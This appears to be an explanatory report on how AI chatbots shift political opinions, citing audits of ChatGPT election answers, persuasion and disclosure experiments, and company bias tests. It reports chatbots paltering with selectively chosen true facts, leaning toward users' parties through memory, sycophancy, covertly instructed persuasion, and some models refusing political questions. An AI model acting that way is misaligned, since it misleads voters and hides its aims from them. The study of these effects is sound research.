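Even in the strictest version, belief rose by 4.6 points, although nearly all the theories were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. An AI can tell someone, truthfully, that governments have experimented on their own citizens and leave them to apply this to the theory under discussion. In the accuracy study, belief still rose by 5.1 points in the conversations that scored highest for truthfulness. In the two GPT-4o studies without the accuracy rule, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims brought belief below its starting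 level, but paltering gives a fact-checker little to correct because each statement is true.

### What a facts-only rule would leave in place

Suppose a city required chatbots that discuss its rent control measure to argue only from facts, without emotional or moral appeals. A landlords' association could no longer use moral reframing, which did worse in Hackenburg's studies than having no strategy, but it could still use the information strategy, which did best. If its chatbot happened to run on GPT-5, the ban might cut the chatbot's persuasive effect nearly in half, but the association could switch to another model.

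An accuracy rule would do more good, though mostly where one side depends on false claims. A chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory, for example, soon runs short of true claims. On rent control, both sides have true facts to draw on, so the rule would stop each from inventing evidence without weakening a well-informed case for either. It also wouldn't stop a chatbot from presenting only the facts that favor one side.

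A limit on the number of facts, which the results on information density might seem to support, would make a chatbot's choice of facts matter more. A chatbot that may give only five facts about the rent cap has to leave out more than one that may give twenty-five. The limit would also make the chatbot less useful to a voter who wants to understand the measure in detail.

All these experiments are weaker evidence about chatbots that nobody has told to persuade. The models argued for an assigned side, and a ban on advocacy would have stopped most of these conversations regardless of the facts they used. None of the studies tested an AI that gave the same one-sided facts without stating the conclusion. Such an AI would comply with the ban, but a voter who had just read two dozen accurate reasons to oppose the rent cap could probably draw the conclusion herself.

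## ChatGPT's election answers and the selection of true statements

A chatbot can favor one side without being told to persuade and without telling anyone how to vote. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project looked for this lean in the answers ChatGPT gave people in their own accounts. Most audits send questions straight to the underlying model, so they leave out ChatGPT's memory, which draws on a user's earlier conversations even when she hasn't asked it to remember anything. A voter who once mentioned where she works may therefore get a different answer about the Senate race.

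The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party and voting plans, but the researchers did not share these with ChatGPT. A browser extension sent each question from the participant's account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Some questions were about candidates' positions, local election news or the current administration, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Others named one of the voter's top issues and asked whom to vote for.

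Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received all four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which had used memory. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so some difference in slant would appear even if memory had no effect. The study therefore subtracted the gap between answers given under the same setting from the gap between answers with and without memory.

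### What memory changed

The judges found that ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 voting-advice answers, both with its memory feature on. Under a narrow reading, Brazil's ban on recommending a vote would allow the other 574.

With memory on, though, answers moved toward the participant's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary), or less than a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale. An answer with memory also differed from one without it by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Memory changed the slant most on questions about news.

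Some individual answers changed much more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3, which recommended the Democratic candidate, with memory on. For a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was prescription drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it. Memory moved his answer toward his own party and also toward the middle, so a shift toward the user's side does not always make an answer less balanced.

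The researchers think the slant comes from what the answers emphasise, because they found no substantial differences in sources or tone. With memory on, answers were only 3% shorter and cited government websites only slightly less often, according to Nieman Lab's extract from the Algorithms+Elections Project. Emphasis is a plausible explanation, but the researchers reached it largely by ruling out the alternatives.

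The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary. When the Algorithms+Elections Project republished it on 18 November, the researchers still warned that the numbers could change. They did not measure whether any answer changed a vote. If the answers do affect voters, they probably divide them, as Batista feared, more than they help either party.

The comparison may also understate personalization. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often has access to a user's full name and rough location. Every participant also sent questions written by political scientists, whereas people normally use their own words, which can change the answer even without memory. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by swapping politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", in otherwise identical questions. The swap reversed the side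 the model supported in 4.2% of pairs for closed commercial models and 16.9% for open-weight ones.

An AI's memory of a user can also change which sources it cites. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models the same search results for questions about the midterms and varied only a short note about the user. Notes saying that the user was a Republican or distrusted mainstream media shifted citations to the right. The note about distrust also raised the citation of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points.

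The Princeton researchers found no substantial difference in sources, but both results can be right. Hagar planted a single explicit statement about the user, while a real account may hold months of conversations about work and cooking with few clues about politics. He also ran the models in an open-source system he controlled rather than in ChatGPT. His experiment shows the effect a clear political memory can have, but the Princeton audit is better evidence of what ordinary users got.

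### How true statements mislead

Suppose a voter wants to know whether a rent cap would reduce the number of tenants who have to move. She has no idea, so she starts at even odds, or 50%. Twelve independent studies address the question. Each study that supports the cap doubles the odds that it works, and each one that counts against it halves them.

If six studies support the cap and six count against it, the doublings and halvings of the odds cancel out, and a voter who hears about all twelve stays at 50%. Suppose instead that a chatbot tells her about four of the supporting studies and one of the others. Four doublings and one halving give odds of 8 to 1, so she ends up 89% sure that the cap works, even though every statement she read was true and the answer looked fair because it mentioned evidence on both sides.

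Reporting an equal number of studies on each side can mislead her just as badly. Suppose there are only eight studies, six for the cap and two against. The full record gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. A chatbot that tries to be balanced reports two studies on each side, which leaves her at 50%. A judge who rates only the slant of the answer might well give this false balance the best possible score, zero.

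Citing studies in proportion doesn't solve the problem either. Three studies for the cap and one against match the ratio in the full record, but they give odds of only 4 to 1, or 80%. Four studies for and none against would bring her to the correct 94%, but she would wrongly think that no study counted against the cap. The chatbot would do better to say that six of the eight studies support the cap, which takes less space than describing any one of them.

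| Full record | Conclusion from full record | Studies the chatbot reports | Conclusion from its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 for, 6 against | 50% | 4 for, 1 against | 89% |
| 6 for, 2 against | 94% | 2 for, 2 against | 50% |
| 6 for, 2 against | 94% | 3 for, 1 against | 80% |

Real evidence is rarely this simple. If several studies use the same data, counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. One careful study can also outweigh several weak ones. And the arithmetic applies only to factual questions. Studies cannot settle how much a tenant's security should matter compared with a landlord's income.

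Checking each statement for accuracy would catch none of the errors in the table. States United's *AI and Elections* reports a similar problem with practical voting questions before the 2026 midterms. Answers from ChatGPT and Google AI were incomplete and inconsistent, even as their accuracy improved.

### When a sceptical reader can correct for it

A voter who knows she is hearing one side can allow for what the speaker left out. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed when this works by modeling a salesman who can hide information about a product but cannot lie about it. He proved that if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and knows he wants to sell as much as possible, she will assume the worst about anything missing, so the salesman can do no better than to reveal everything relevant.

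Suppose there are six studies on each side, and the voter knows that there are twelve in total and that the speaker wants her to support the cap. If he reports four studies for the cap and one against, she assumes that the seven missing studies are all against it. With a count of four to eight, she is only 6% sure that the cap works. The speaker does better by reporting all six supporting studies. She then correctly assumes that the other six are against the cap and ends up 50% sure, as she would if she had seen all twelve.

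This depends on her having time for all the evidence. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman can then report the most favourable ones. If the voter has time for five studies, the speaker names five that support the cap. A trusting voter doubles the odds after each one and reaches 97%.

A sceptical voter realises that he would have named five supporting studies whenever he had at least five. If each supporting study doubles the odds that the cap works and each opposing one halves them, two thirds of studies must be supportive when the cap works and one third when it doesn't. He would then have at least five supporting studies out of twelve about 98% of the time when the cap works and 37% when it doesn't. This gives her odds of about 2.7 to 1 that the cap works, or a probability of 73%. The full record supports only 50%, so she has corrected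 about half of the error.

Someone asking ChatGPT about a rent cap usually knows much less than Milgrom's buyer. She doesn't know how many studies exist, a case Milgrom left open, and she may not know whether the answer is slanted or in which direction. Scepticism can then mislead her too. If the chatbot has reported all the evidence and most of it supports the cap, a voter who suspects it of hiding contrary evidence will reject a sound conclusion.

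Tailoring the selection to each voter can also mislead those who don't realise it is happening. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models a campaign that can show a voter only one of two things about its candidate and picks the one she will like more. Suppose she would score each from 0 to 10, with every score equally likely, and the one she sees is an 8. She expects the other to be a 5 if she thinks the campaign chose at random, but a 4 if she knows how it chose, because the other must then be below 8. Hoffmann and colleagues show that tailoring can even help wary voters, because they can infer something about the item they don't see from the one they do.

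*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which people with private information revealed it only when it was favourable. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Voters may not get such feedback on a chatbot's answers, because they may never learn which studies it left out, whereas a shopper may find out within a week that a product is bad.

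### Telling people about the persuasion

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether people resist an AI more when they know something about its aim or methods. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions, taken from the strategy that worked best in Hackenburg's experiments, were to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide this goal.

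The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who saw no disclosure, and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Among participants who saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, it moved opinions by 6.3 points, about half as much. The instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

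The plain label probably failed because it gave people no new information. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. On this evidence, that rule does little to protect people from a one-sided selection of facts.

Showing people the instructions worked much better, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the instructions' different parts. Learning that a chatbot was told to hide its goal might make people suspicious whatever the goal is. The researchers also chose issues on which AI had been persuasive before, and they required at least two rounds of conversation. In a real campaign, some people would close the chat as soon as they saw the disclosure, while others might learn to ignore it after seeing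 it many times. A campaign could also write a dishonest disclosure.

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much vaguer warning on 3,208 Americans in two studies. The warning said that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that a model may present information "in a biased or selective way". Participants then talked to an AI that tried to change their minds about housing policy in one study and one of fifteen political topics in the other. Across both studies, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

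In the second study, some participants also learned which position the AI would argue for. This made no significant difference, as the change in opinion fell by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The result is compatible with Milgrom's argument, in which the buyer has to know what the salesman wants, because the AI argued for one side over at least three exchanges and people given only the general warning could work out its position. The estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from knowing the position in advance.

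In both experiments, people still changed their opinions about half as much as they did without a warning or a disclosure of intent. Neither experiment shows whether that was the right amount. Some of the remaining change may come from sound evidence that people had not known, and some from one-sided selection that they failed to discount. To separate the two, researchers would have to show another group the full evidence and measure their opinions afterward.

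The warning's effect on honest answers matters more for ordinary chatbot use. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging, but they did not test the warning on an AI that gave a fair account. The lean in the Princeton audit was tiny, so if a warning made voters discount everything ChatGPT told them about an election, the good information they lost could outweigh the bias they avoided.

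### Framing in AI-written summaries

A chatbot's choice of words can also affect a reader, even when it leaves out nothing important. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) examined how 27 AI systems summarized BBC News articles in one sentence. One article was about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages sold in South Africa. The human-written summary reported the finding, while an AI summary described a "growing scandal" over meat products. Both fit the facts, but the AI summary also conveys a judgment about them.

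Three OpenAI models labelled 15,499 summaries as framed or not framed, and the researchers adjusted the results using expert judgments of 320 summaries. Larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and Llama, often framed the news more than people did. People framed about 53% of their political news summaries, and nearly all of the larger models exceeded that rate.

Pastorino and Moosavi count selective emphasis as framing, along with loaded words, and anyone who summarises a whole article in one sentence has to emphasise something. A rule that forbade framing on this definition would reject about half of the human summaries of political news. The label also doesn't record which party the framing benefits, and the AI systems tested are old.

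*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) examined how four small or older models changed the tone of NPR and CNN news interviews when summarising them. Between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different tone from the original, as classified by another AI model. Many neutral interviews became negative, but a larger number of negative interviews became neutral.

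Between 4% and 6% of the interview summaries also drew noticeably more on the beginning of the interview than on the middle. If a supporter of rent control speaks first and a landlord speaks later, such a summary could favour the supporter simply because she spoke first, and a voter who reads only the summary would be unable to tell.

### Whether selection and framing are persuasion

If persuasion depends on the speaker's aim, the chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was persuading, because it had instructions to choose facts that would change people's minds. ChatGPT's lean toward a user's own party probably does not count as persuasion, since nothing in the audit suggests that OpenAI wanted Democrats and Republicans to hear different things. A company that measured such a lean and left it in place would be harder to excuse, though it would still be tolerating the bias rather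 than intending it.

A test based on content would not count selection as persuasion, because a list of true facts states no conclusion, however one-sided it is. The test would catch some framing, since a phrase like "growing scandal" states a judgment, but it would miss more subtle choices of emphasis. A regulator could also compare each answer with a full list of relevant facts, but someone would have to write that list, and supporters of the two Senate candidates in Ohio would be unlikely to agree on what belongs in it.

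If persuasion is defined by its effect, both selection and framing are persuasion whenever they change opinions. In the rent cap example, selection alone raised the voter's confidence from 50% to 89%. The experiments give less direct evidence of what selection does alone, because the chatbots also argued openly for a position.

The test of effect also gives a strange result when six studies support the cap and two count against it. A chatbot that reports all eight moves the voter from 50% to 94%, so its answer counts as persuasion. A chatbot that reports only two studies from each side leaves her at 50%, so its answer doesn't count as persuasion, even though it misled her about the evidence. To catch this, an auditor would have to compare her final opinion with the one she would have formed from the full record, rather than with her initial opinion.

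## Opinion change in conversations where the AI was not told to persuade

When a voter asks a chatbot about a rent cap, usually nobody has told the chatbot to persuade her. In an unsteered conversation, the AI has no instruction to persuade or take a side. If unsteered conversations still change opinions, a ban on advocacy will not remove that influence.

An early sign that chatbots can change political opinions without being told to persuade came from the 2024 US presidential race. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) recruited 935 registered voters while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee. Most of them had a five-exchange conversation about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Nearly 20% of Trump's initial supporters became less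 firm in their support, and 24% of neutral participants moved to Biden. But according to Stray, the models had instructions to include their "own subjective thoughts". Sharing such thoughts on two candidates is close to advocacy, so the study is weak evidence about people who just want information.

### Three later experiments

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) first measured the political positions of dozens of AI models by asking each to pretend to be a US voter and to support or oppose a list of policies. The researchers then gave 1,523 Americans four proposals each, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, they randomly assigned participants either to give an opinion straight away or to discuss it with an AI for three minutes first. In the steered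 conversations, they instructed the AI to argue for one side. In the unsteered ones, they told it only to stay on topic and behave naturally, but they picked models whose measured positions on that issue were among the most conservative or the most liberal.

Participants then supported or opposed the proposal, and the researchers checked whether their position matched the model's. Steering the model increased matches by 10.6 percentage points compared with leaving it unsteered. The unsteered conversations had no detectable effect (−0.2 points). The researchers had decided beforehand on the smallest effect they would treat as meaningful, which was slightly larger than the 3.5-point average across steered and unsteered conversations. The data rule out an effect that large in unsteered conversations, but not one of about a point, which could still decide a close election.

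The first version of the same paper came to the opposite conclusion. It reported that people who discussed an issue with a chatbot to get information were up to five points more likely to share the chatbot's preferences. The current version deserves more weight because it uses a new sample, which the researchers collected after settling the design.

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, found that participants' views shifted. They recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned three quarters of them to discuss one of twelve topics with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The rest formed a control group and talked to a chatbot about travel. The topics covered 65 proposals, including a wealth tax and ranked-choice voting. More than half were about chatbots, such as making them as humanlike as possible.

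The models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker. The participants' instructions probably shaped the conversations more. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, those instructions encouraged people to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner, and supplied an opening message to that effect. Participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 before and after a conversation that lasted ten minutes on average. Counting changes in either direction, ratings changed by an average of 0.94 points on the general political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. About 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their views.

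*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) found that opinions shifted in one direction after spoken conversations with an AI. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far). Some then talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. In the unsteered version, the model was told only that the other person wanted to discuss whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and to keep its replies short and the conversation going. People in the control group instead recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

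Compared with the control group, the unsteered conversation moved people who began in the middle of the scale 0.37 points toward "not far enough". That would be 3.7 points on a 100-point scale, less than half the shift in Hackenburg's experiments when models were simply told to persuade. People who started closer to "too far" moved more. The shift grew to 0.96 points when the researchers told GPT-4o to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and opinion moved 0.38 points the other way when they told it to maintain the opposite.

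### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Length of conversation | Comparison group | Measure of change | Result without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, four political issues | 3 minutes | No conversation, or a balanced one | Support or opposition afterward, matched to the model's side | No detectable effect |
| Text, 65 proposals | About 10 minutes | Conversation about travel | Ratings from 0 to 10, before and after | Individuals changed by 0.94 to 1.30 points |
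| Voice, feminism | About 10 minutes | Recording of one's own views | Rating from 0 to 10, before and after | Net shift of 0.37 points |

The findings disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Suppose ten people rate the rent cap before and after talking to a chatbot, and five go up by two points while five go down by two. Every rating has changed by two points, but the group's average hasn't moved. Hewitt and colleagues' figures of 0.94 and 1.30 measure individual change, which would be high in this case, while Aldahoul and colleagues measured net movement and would have found none. Some people also give a slightly different answer the second time by chance, which adds to individual change. This chance variation can't explain all of the individual change, since views shifted significantly more than in the travel group.

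Aldahoul and colleagues also looked for movement toward the model's political leaning. Their main test compares people who talked to conservative-leaning models with people who talked to liberal-leaning ones. If both kinds of model raised support for a tax by five points, the test would show no effect. This could well happen, because Hewitt and colleagues found that their six models influenced people in very similar ways. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared each group with people who had no conversation or a deliberately balanced one, and again found no difference. That makes a large general shift to the left or the right unlikely, but a shift to the left on taxes and to the right on policing could still cancel out.

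It is also doubtful that the unsteered models expressed their measured leanings in conversation. A model that has to answer "support" or "oppose" while pretending to be a voter may set out both sides when someone asks it for help. The same paper offers some evidence for this. When five other models answered 883 political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT, a panel of AI judges classified between 64% and 80% of each model's answers as neutral. The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a conservative-leaning model on gun control, but 17.6% of its answers to the real questions leaned liberal and only 2.8% leaned conservative. Those questions covered many other subjects, so this doesn't show how it talked about guns. But if the models mostly sounded neutral, participants saw little political leaning that could influence them.

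The experiments also differ in how small a change they could detect. Someone who goes from mild to strong support for a tax still answers "support", so Aldahoul's measure misses the change. The researchers also didn't ask for opinions beforehand, partly so that the AI would have no stated opinion to mirror. In the voice study, people's opinions beforehand explained 74% of the variation in their opinions afterward, so adjusting for them makes a small shift much easier to detect. Three minutes is also a short time to change anyone's mind.

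The voice study has the opposite weakness, since it tested only one model on one topic. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, was among the most liberal models in Aldahoul's voter survey, and a liberal lean is likely to show on feminism. Frantzi and colleagues note that widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer, and that social norms may have affected what people were willing to say. The comparison group made a short recording while the others talked for ten minutes, so some of the shift may come from spending longer on the subject, whether with an AI or with anyone else.

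These results can all be true if unsteered chatbots change many individual minds and sometimes move a whole group on a particular subject, but seldom move people toward the position a model gives in a questionnaire. To test this directly, researchers would have to use the same proposals, models and ten-minute conversations throughout, and report individual change, net change and change toward the model's side from the same data. They would also have to follow people for longer, because all three experiments measured opinion right after a single conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of one conversation to fade, but point out that people return to the same assistant repeatedly, so small shifts could also build up.

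### Deliberative polls as a standard

None of these measures can show whether a change of opinion was an improvement. Hewitt and colleagues propose judging an AI's influence by comparing it with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers survey a random sample of citizens on an issue. The participants then read balanced material, discuss the issue in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the survey again. The second survey is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and help to consider the issue properly.

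This standard is appealing because people who disagree about a wealth tax may still agree on a fair way to change one's mind about it, without settling in advance which direction opinion should move. Participants also learn new facts and hear from people on the other side, so those who change their minds probably do so for reasons they accept.

Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with between 393 and 962 participants each. For every proposal, they compared the average change in the poll with the average change after AI conversations. For example, if deliberation had raised support for ranked-choice voting and lowered support for a wealth tax, they would check whether the chatbots had done the same. The two sets of changes were positively associated, and the association was statistically significant for both the general political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals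 about chatbots (p = 0.01). People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. The association also means that individuals' changes in opposite directions did not fully cancel out.

The researchers take this as a sign that the influence was broadly desirable, but the association is a fairly weak test of that. A chatbot with a fixed lean to the left would match the polls on every proposal where deliberation also moves people to the left. A chatbot could also move people three times as far as the polls did and still show a strong association. The pattern held within groups of participants with the same party or similar initial views, which makes it unlikely that the chatbots were just flattering people, but the models could still all share a lean.

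The AI conversations also didn't bring people's opinions closer together. The standard deviation of opinion, which measures how widely people's ratings vary, fell by 0.13 points in the polls but rose after AI conversations, by 0.11 on the general political proposals and 0.10 on the ones about chatbots. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after AI conversations (+0.03).

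Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear, might explain the difference, though they did not test this. That explanation would fit Batista's worry that chatbots leave people surer of what they already thought, but the voice study gives some reason to doubt it. An AI judge found sycophancy in 98% of the unsteered conversations. Across all the AI conversations, sycophancy was associated with people finding the chatbot more agreeable and more persuasive, but not with any measurable change in their opinions. However, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, so a modest link would have been hard to detect.

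The chatbots may not have caused the wider spread. The increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). In the voice study, the standard deviation grew from 2.74 to 2.88 in the unsteered group, but it also grew from 2.50 to 2.72 among people who only recorded their own views. Thinking about an issue and then rating it again may be enough to push some people toward the ends of the scale. The failure to narrow disagreement is harder to dismiss. Deliberative polls may narrow disagreement because participants have to listen to people who disagree with them, which someone alone with a chatbot never has to do.

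Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their standard. Experts still have to choose what goes into the reading material, so the standard doesn't avoid the problem of selection. The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the participants were American. Polls also go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed within a few years. An AI might sometimes do better than a poll by telling people something the organizers had left out. The researchers would therefore want someone to investigate each large difference between the two before treating it as a fault, and they would be especially concerned about differences that benefit the company that makes the AI. Hardly any city could afford a deliberative poll on its rent control measure.

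### Whether an AI should have no influence at all

A simpler standard, which would need no polls, would require conversations with an AI to leave political opinions unchanged. Stray objects that a model trained to meet this standard would have to withhold good reasons or argue against them whenever the evidence favors one side. He thinks a news bot that could never change anyone's views would be as dysfunctional as a school that didn't teach.

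This is a convincing argument against requiring that a chatbot have no effect on opinions. In the earlier example with six studies for the rent cap and two against, a voter who starts at 50% should end at 94%, and a chatbot can keep her at 50% only by giving her a distorted picture of the evidence. Requiring no change in the average opinion, rather than in each person's, would help a little. If the evidence is evenly balanced, people who had overrated either side can move toward the middle without shifting the average. But when the evidence favors one side, the average should move too.

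The argument doesn't work against every rule based on effects. Suppose a deliberative poll raises average support for the rent cap from 5.0 to 6.2 on a ten-point scale, and a regulator compares three chatbots with the poll.

| Chatbot | Change in average support | Distance from no change | Distance from the poll's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds the best reasons | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Gives the main reasons on both sides | +1.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
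| Gives only reasons for the cap | +3.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

A rule that a chatbot must not change people's opinions would favor a chatbot that withholds the best reasons. Developers would gain nothing by hiding the main reasons on either side if the rule were based on the poll, because it would favor a chatbot that gives them.

A regulator could also require chatbots from different companies to change people's opinions by similar amounts. Chatbots could still give good reasons, since those are available to every company. This rule would catch a company that quietly tilted its chatbot toward one party, and it would not require polls. However, it would miss any bias that all the chatbots share. The six models in *DeliberationBench* had similar effects, which could be due to either a shared bias or sound reasoning.

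Part of Stray's argument does apply to these other rules. He objects that training for zero influence can't distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones, and the same is true of any rule based only on how far opinion moves. A chatbot that raised support for the cap to 6.2 with invented statistics would still match the poll. Such rules can also pressure a model to withhold good reasons, as training for zero influence does. If a strong new study of rent control appears after the poll, a model trained to match the poll will have to play it down. Training for zero influence is the extreme case, because it treats whatever people thought before the conversation as the right answer.

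Hewitt and colleagues accept much of this and say developers should not use their benchmark as a training target. It is more useful as a check on finished models, where an auditor can use large gaps from the polls to choose which conversations to read. The auditor would then have to judge the reasons given in those conversations, or use a standard that doesn't depend on effects, such as Stray's own proposal to ask people on each side whether an answer represents them fairly.

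Stray takes the same view of the 2024 election experiment. He argues that whether the shift toward Biden indicates bias depends on why people moved. Potter and colleagues found that neutral voters moved further when the models' replies leaned more toward Biden. But a reply can lean toward a candidate because it leaves out his failures or because it gives sound arguments for his policies, and the size of the shift doesn't show which.

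## How AI companies define and test even-handed answers

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules for what their chatbots' political answers should contain, and they use other AI models to check whether the answers comply. These tests don't measure whether the answers change anyone's opinion.

### Rules for political answers

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on any topic, and should represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. If asked about the rent control measure, Claude would state as fact which buildings the cap covers, but give both sides' views on whether capping rents is fair. It should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and avoid volunteering political opinions. Anthropic also trains it to respond with information or a range of views, rather than an opinion of its own, when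 a user asks what it thinks about abortion or gun control.

These rules are based on a principle in Claude's constitution, where Anthropic describes the values it wants the model to have: Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and rigor. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company rewards answers that fit such values during training, then repeats the instructions on neutrality in the system prompt, a text that Claude receives before every conversation on Claude.ai.

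OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that consists mostly of instructions to the company's models. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists instructions to assume an objective point of view and to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes the result as a chatbot that is objective by default, with the user in control, and adds that ChatGPT should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people in a particular direction. This is a rule against selective omission, which Brazil's ban hardly addresses, but it applies only when the omission is meant to nudge. The small lean toward users' own parties in the Princeton audit would probably not break it.

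Both companies allow their models to write a one-sided essay when a user asks for one. Anthropic wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints, in terms that people who hold them would recognize as their own. The content of such an essay is advocacy, but the companies consider it acceptable because the user requested it. Brazil, by contrast, forbids chatbots to recommend a vote even on request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends this deference to users on grounds of autonomy and intellectual freedom, arguing that OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone if its models followed only the instructions it thought good for society.

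This doesn't fit easily with one of the character traits Anthropic has used in training Claude, which is that it does not generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views". A persuasive essay could do that once the user posts it online.

OpenAI and Anthropic also have different rules on campaigning. OpenAI forbids using its products for mass messaging that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure. A landlords' association could have ChatGPT draft an internal briefing on the rent cap, but not thousands of messages to voters. Anthropic forbids deceptive campaigns, but in its safety tests it counts a request for campaign content as legitimate. Developers who build products on Claude don't have to follow the even-handedness rules and can configure it to reflect their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy.

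### Refusal

A chatbot could avoid favoring anyone by declining to answer. In late 2025, researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave seven chatbots two political quizzes and told them to choose from the listed answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most answered after one or two nudges. Google's Gemini consistently refused, saying that as an AI it had no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused much more often than the version before it.

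Gemini's refusals were narrower than they look, because the quizzes asked for the chatbot's own preferences. When Anthropic gave Gemini 2.5 Pro other political tasks, such as writing persuasive essays, it refused fewer than 9% of them. In Brazil the following spring, Gemini ranked presidential candidates for AFP. Google's chatbot could still greatly influence people's opinions without giving its own.

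A chatbot that refused every political question could not select or frame information. But it would be useless to someone who wanted to know what the rent control measure does, and she would probably ask another chatbot. OpenAI and Anthropic both count needless refusals as a fault.

### Comparing answers to paired prompts

Anthropic's test pairs requests on the same topic from opposite political sides. The 2025 version had 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, including essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three criteria. For even-handedness, it checked whether both answers were helpful and similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether each answer acknowledged opposing views and whether the tested model refused the request.

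eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives an example of a pair. One prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the law weakens it. Suppose the model answers the first with three detailed paragraphs about the millions of people who gained insurance and the ban on turning away applicants who are already ill. It answers the second with four bullet points about rising premiums and canceled plans, then notes that supporters of the law dispute them.

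The grader should fail this pair on even-handedness because one argument is much more developed than the other. It should also record that only the second answer acknowledges the other side, and that the model refused neither request. If the model had written three well-supported paragraphs both times, the pair would pass, even though each essay would be entirely one-sided. The even-handedness score is roughly the percentage of pairs that pass.

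| Model, November 2025 | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | almost never |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | under 31% | under 9% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% | 9% |

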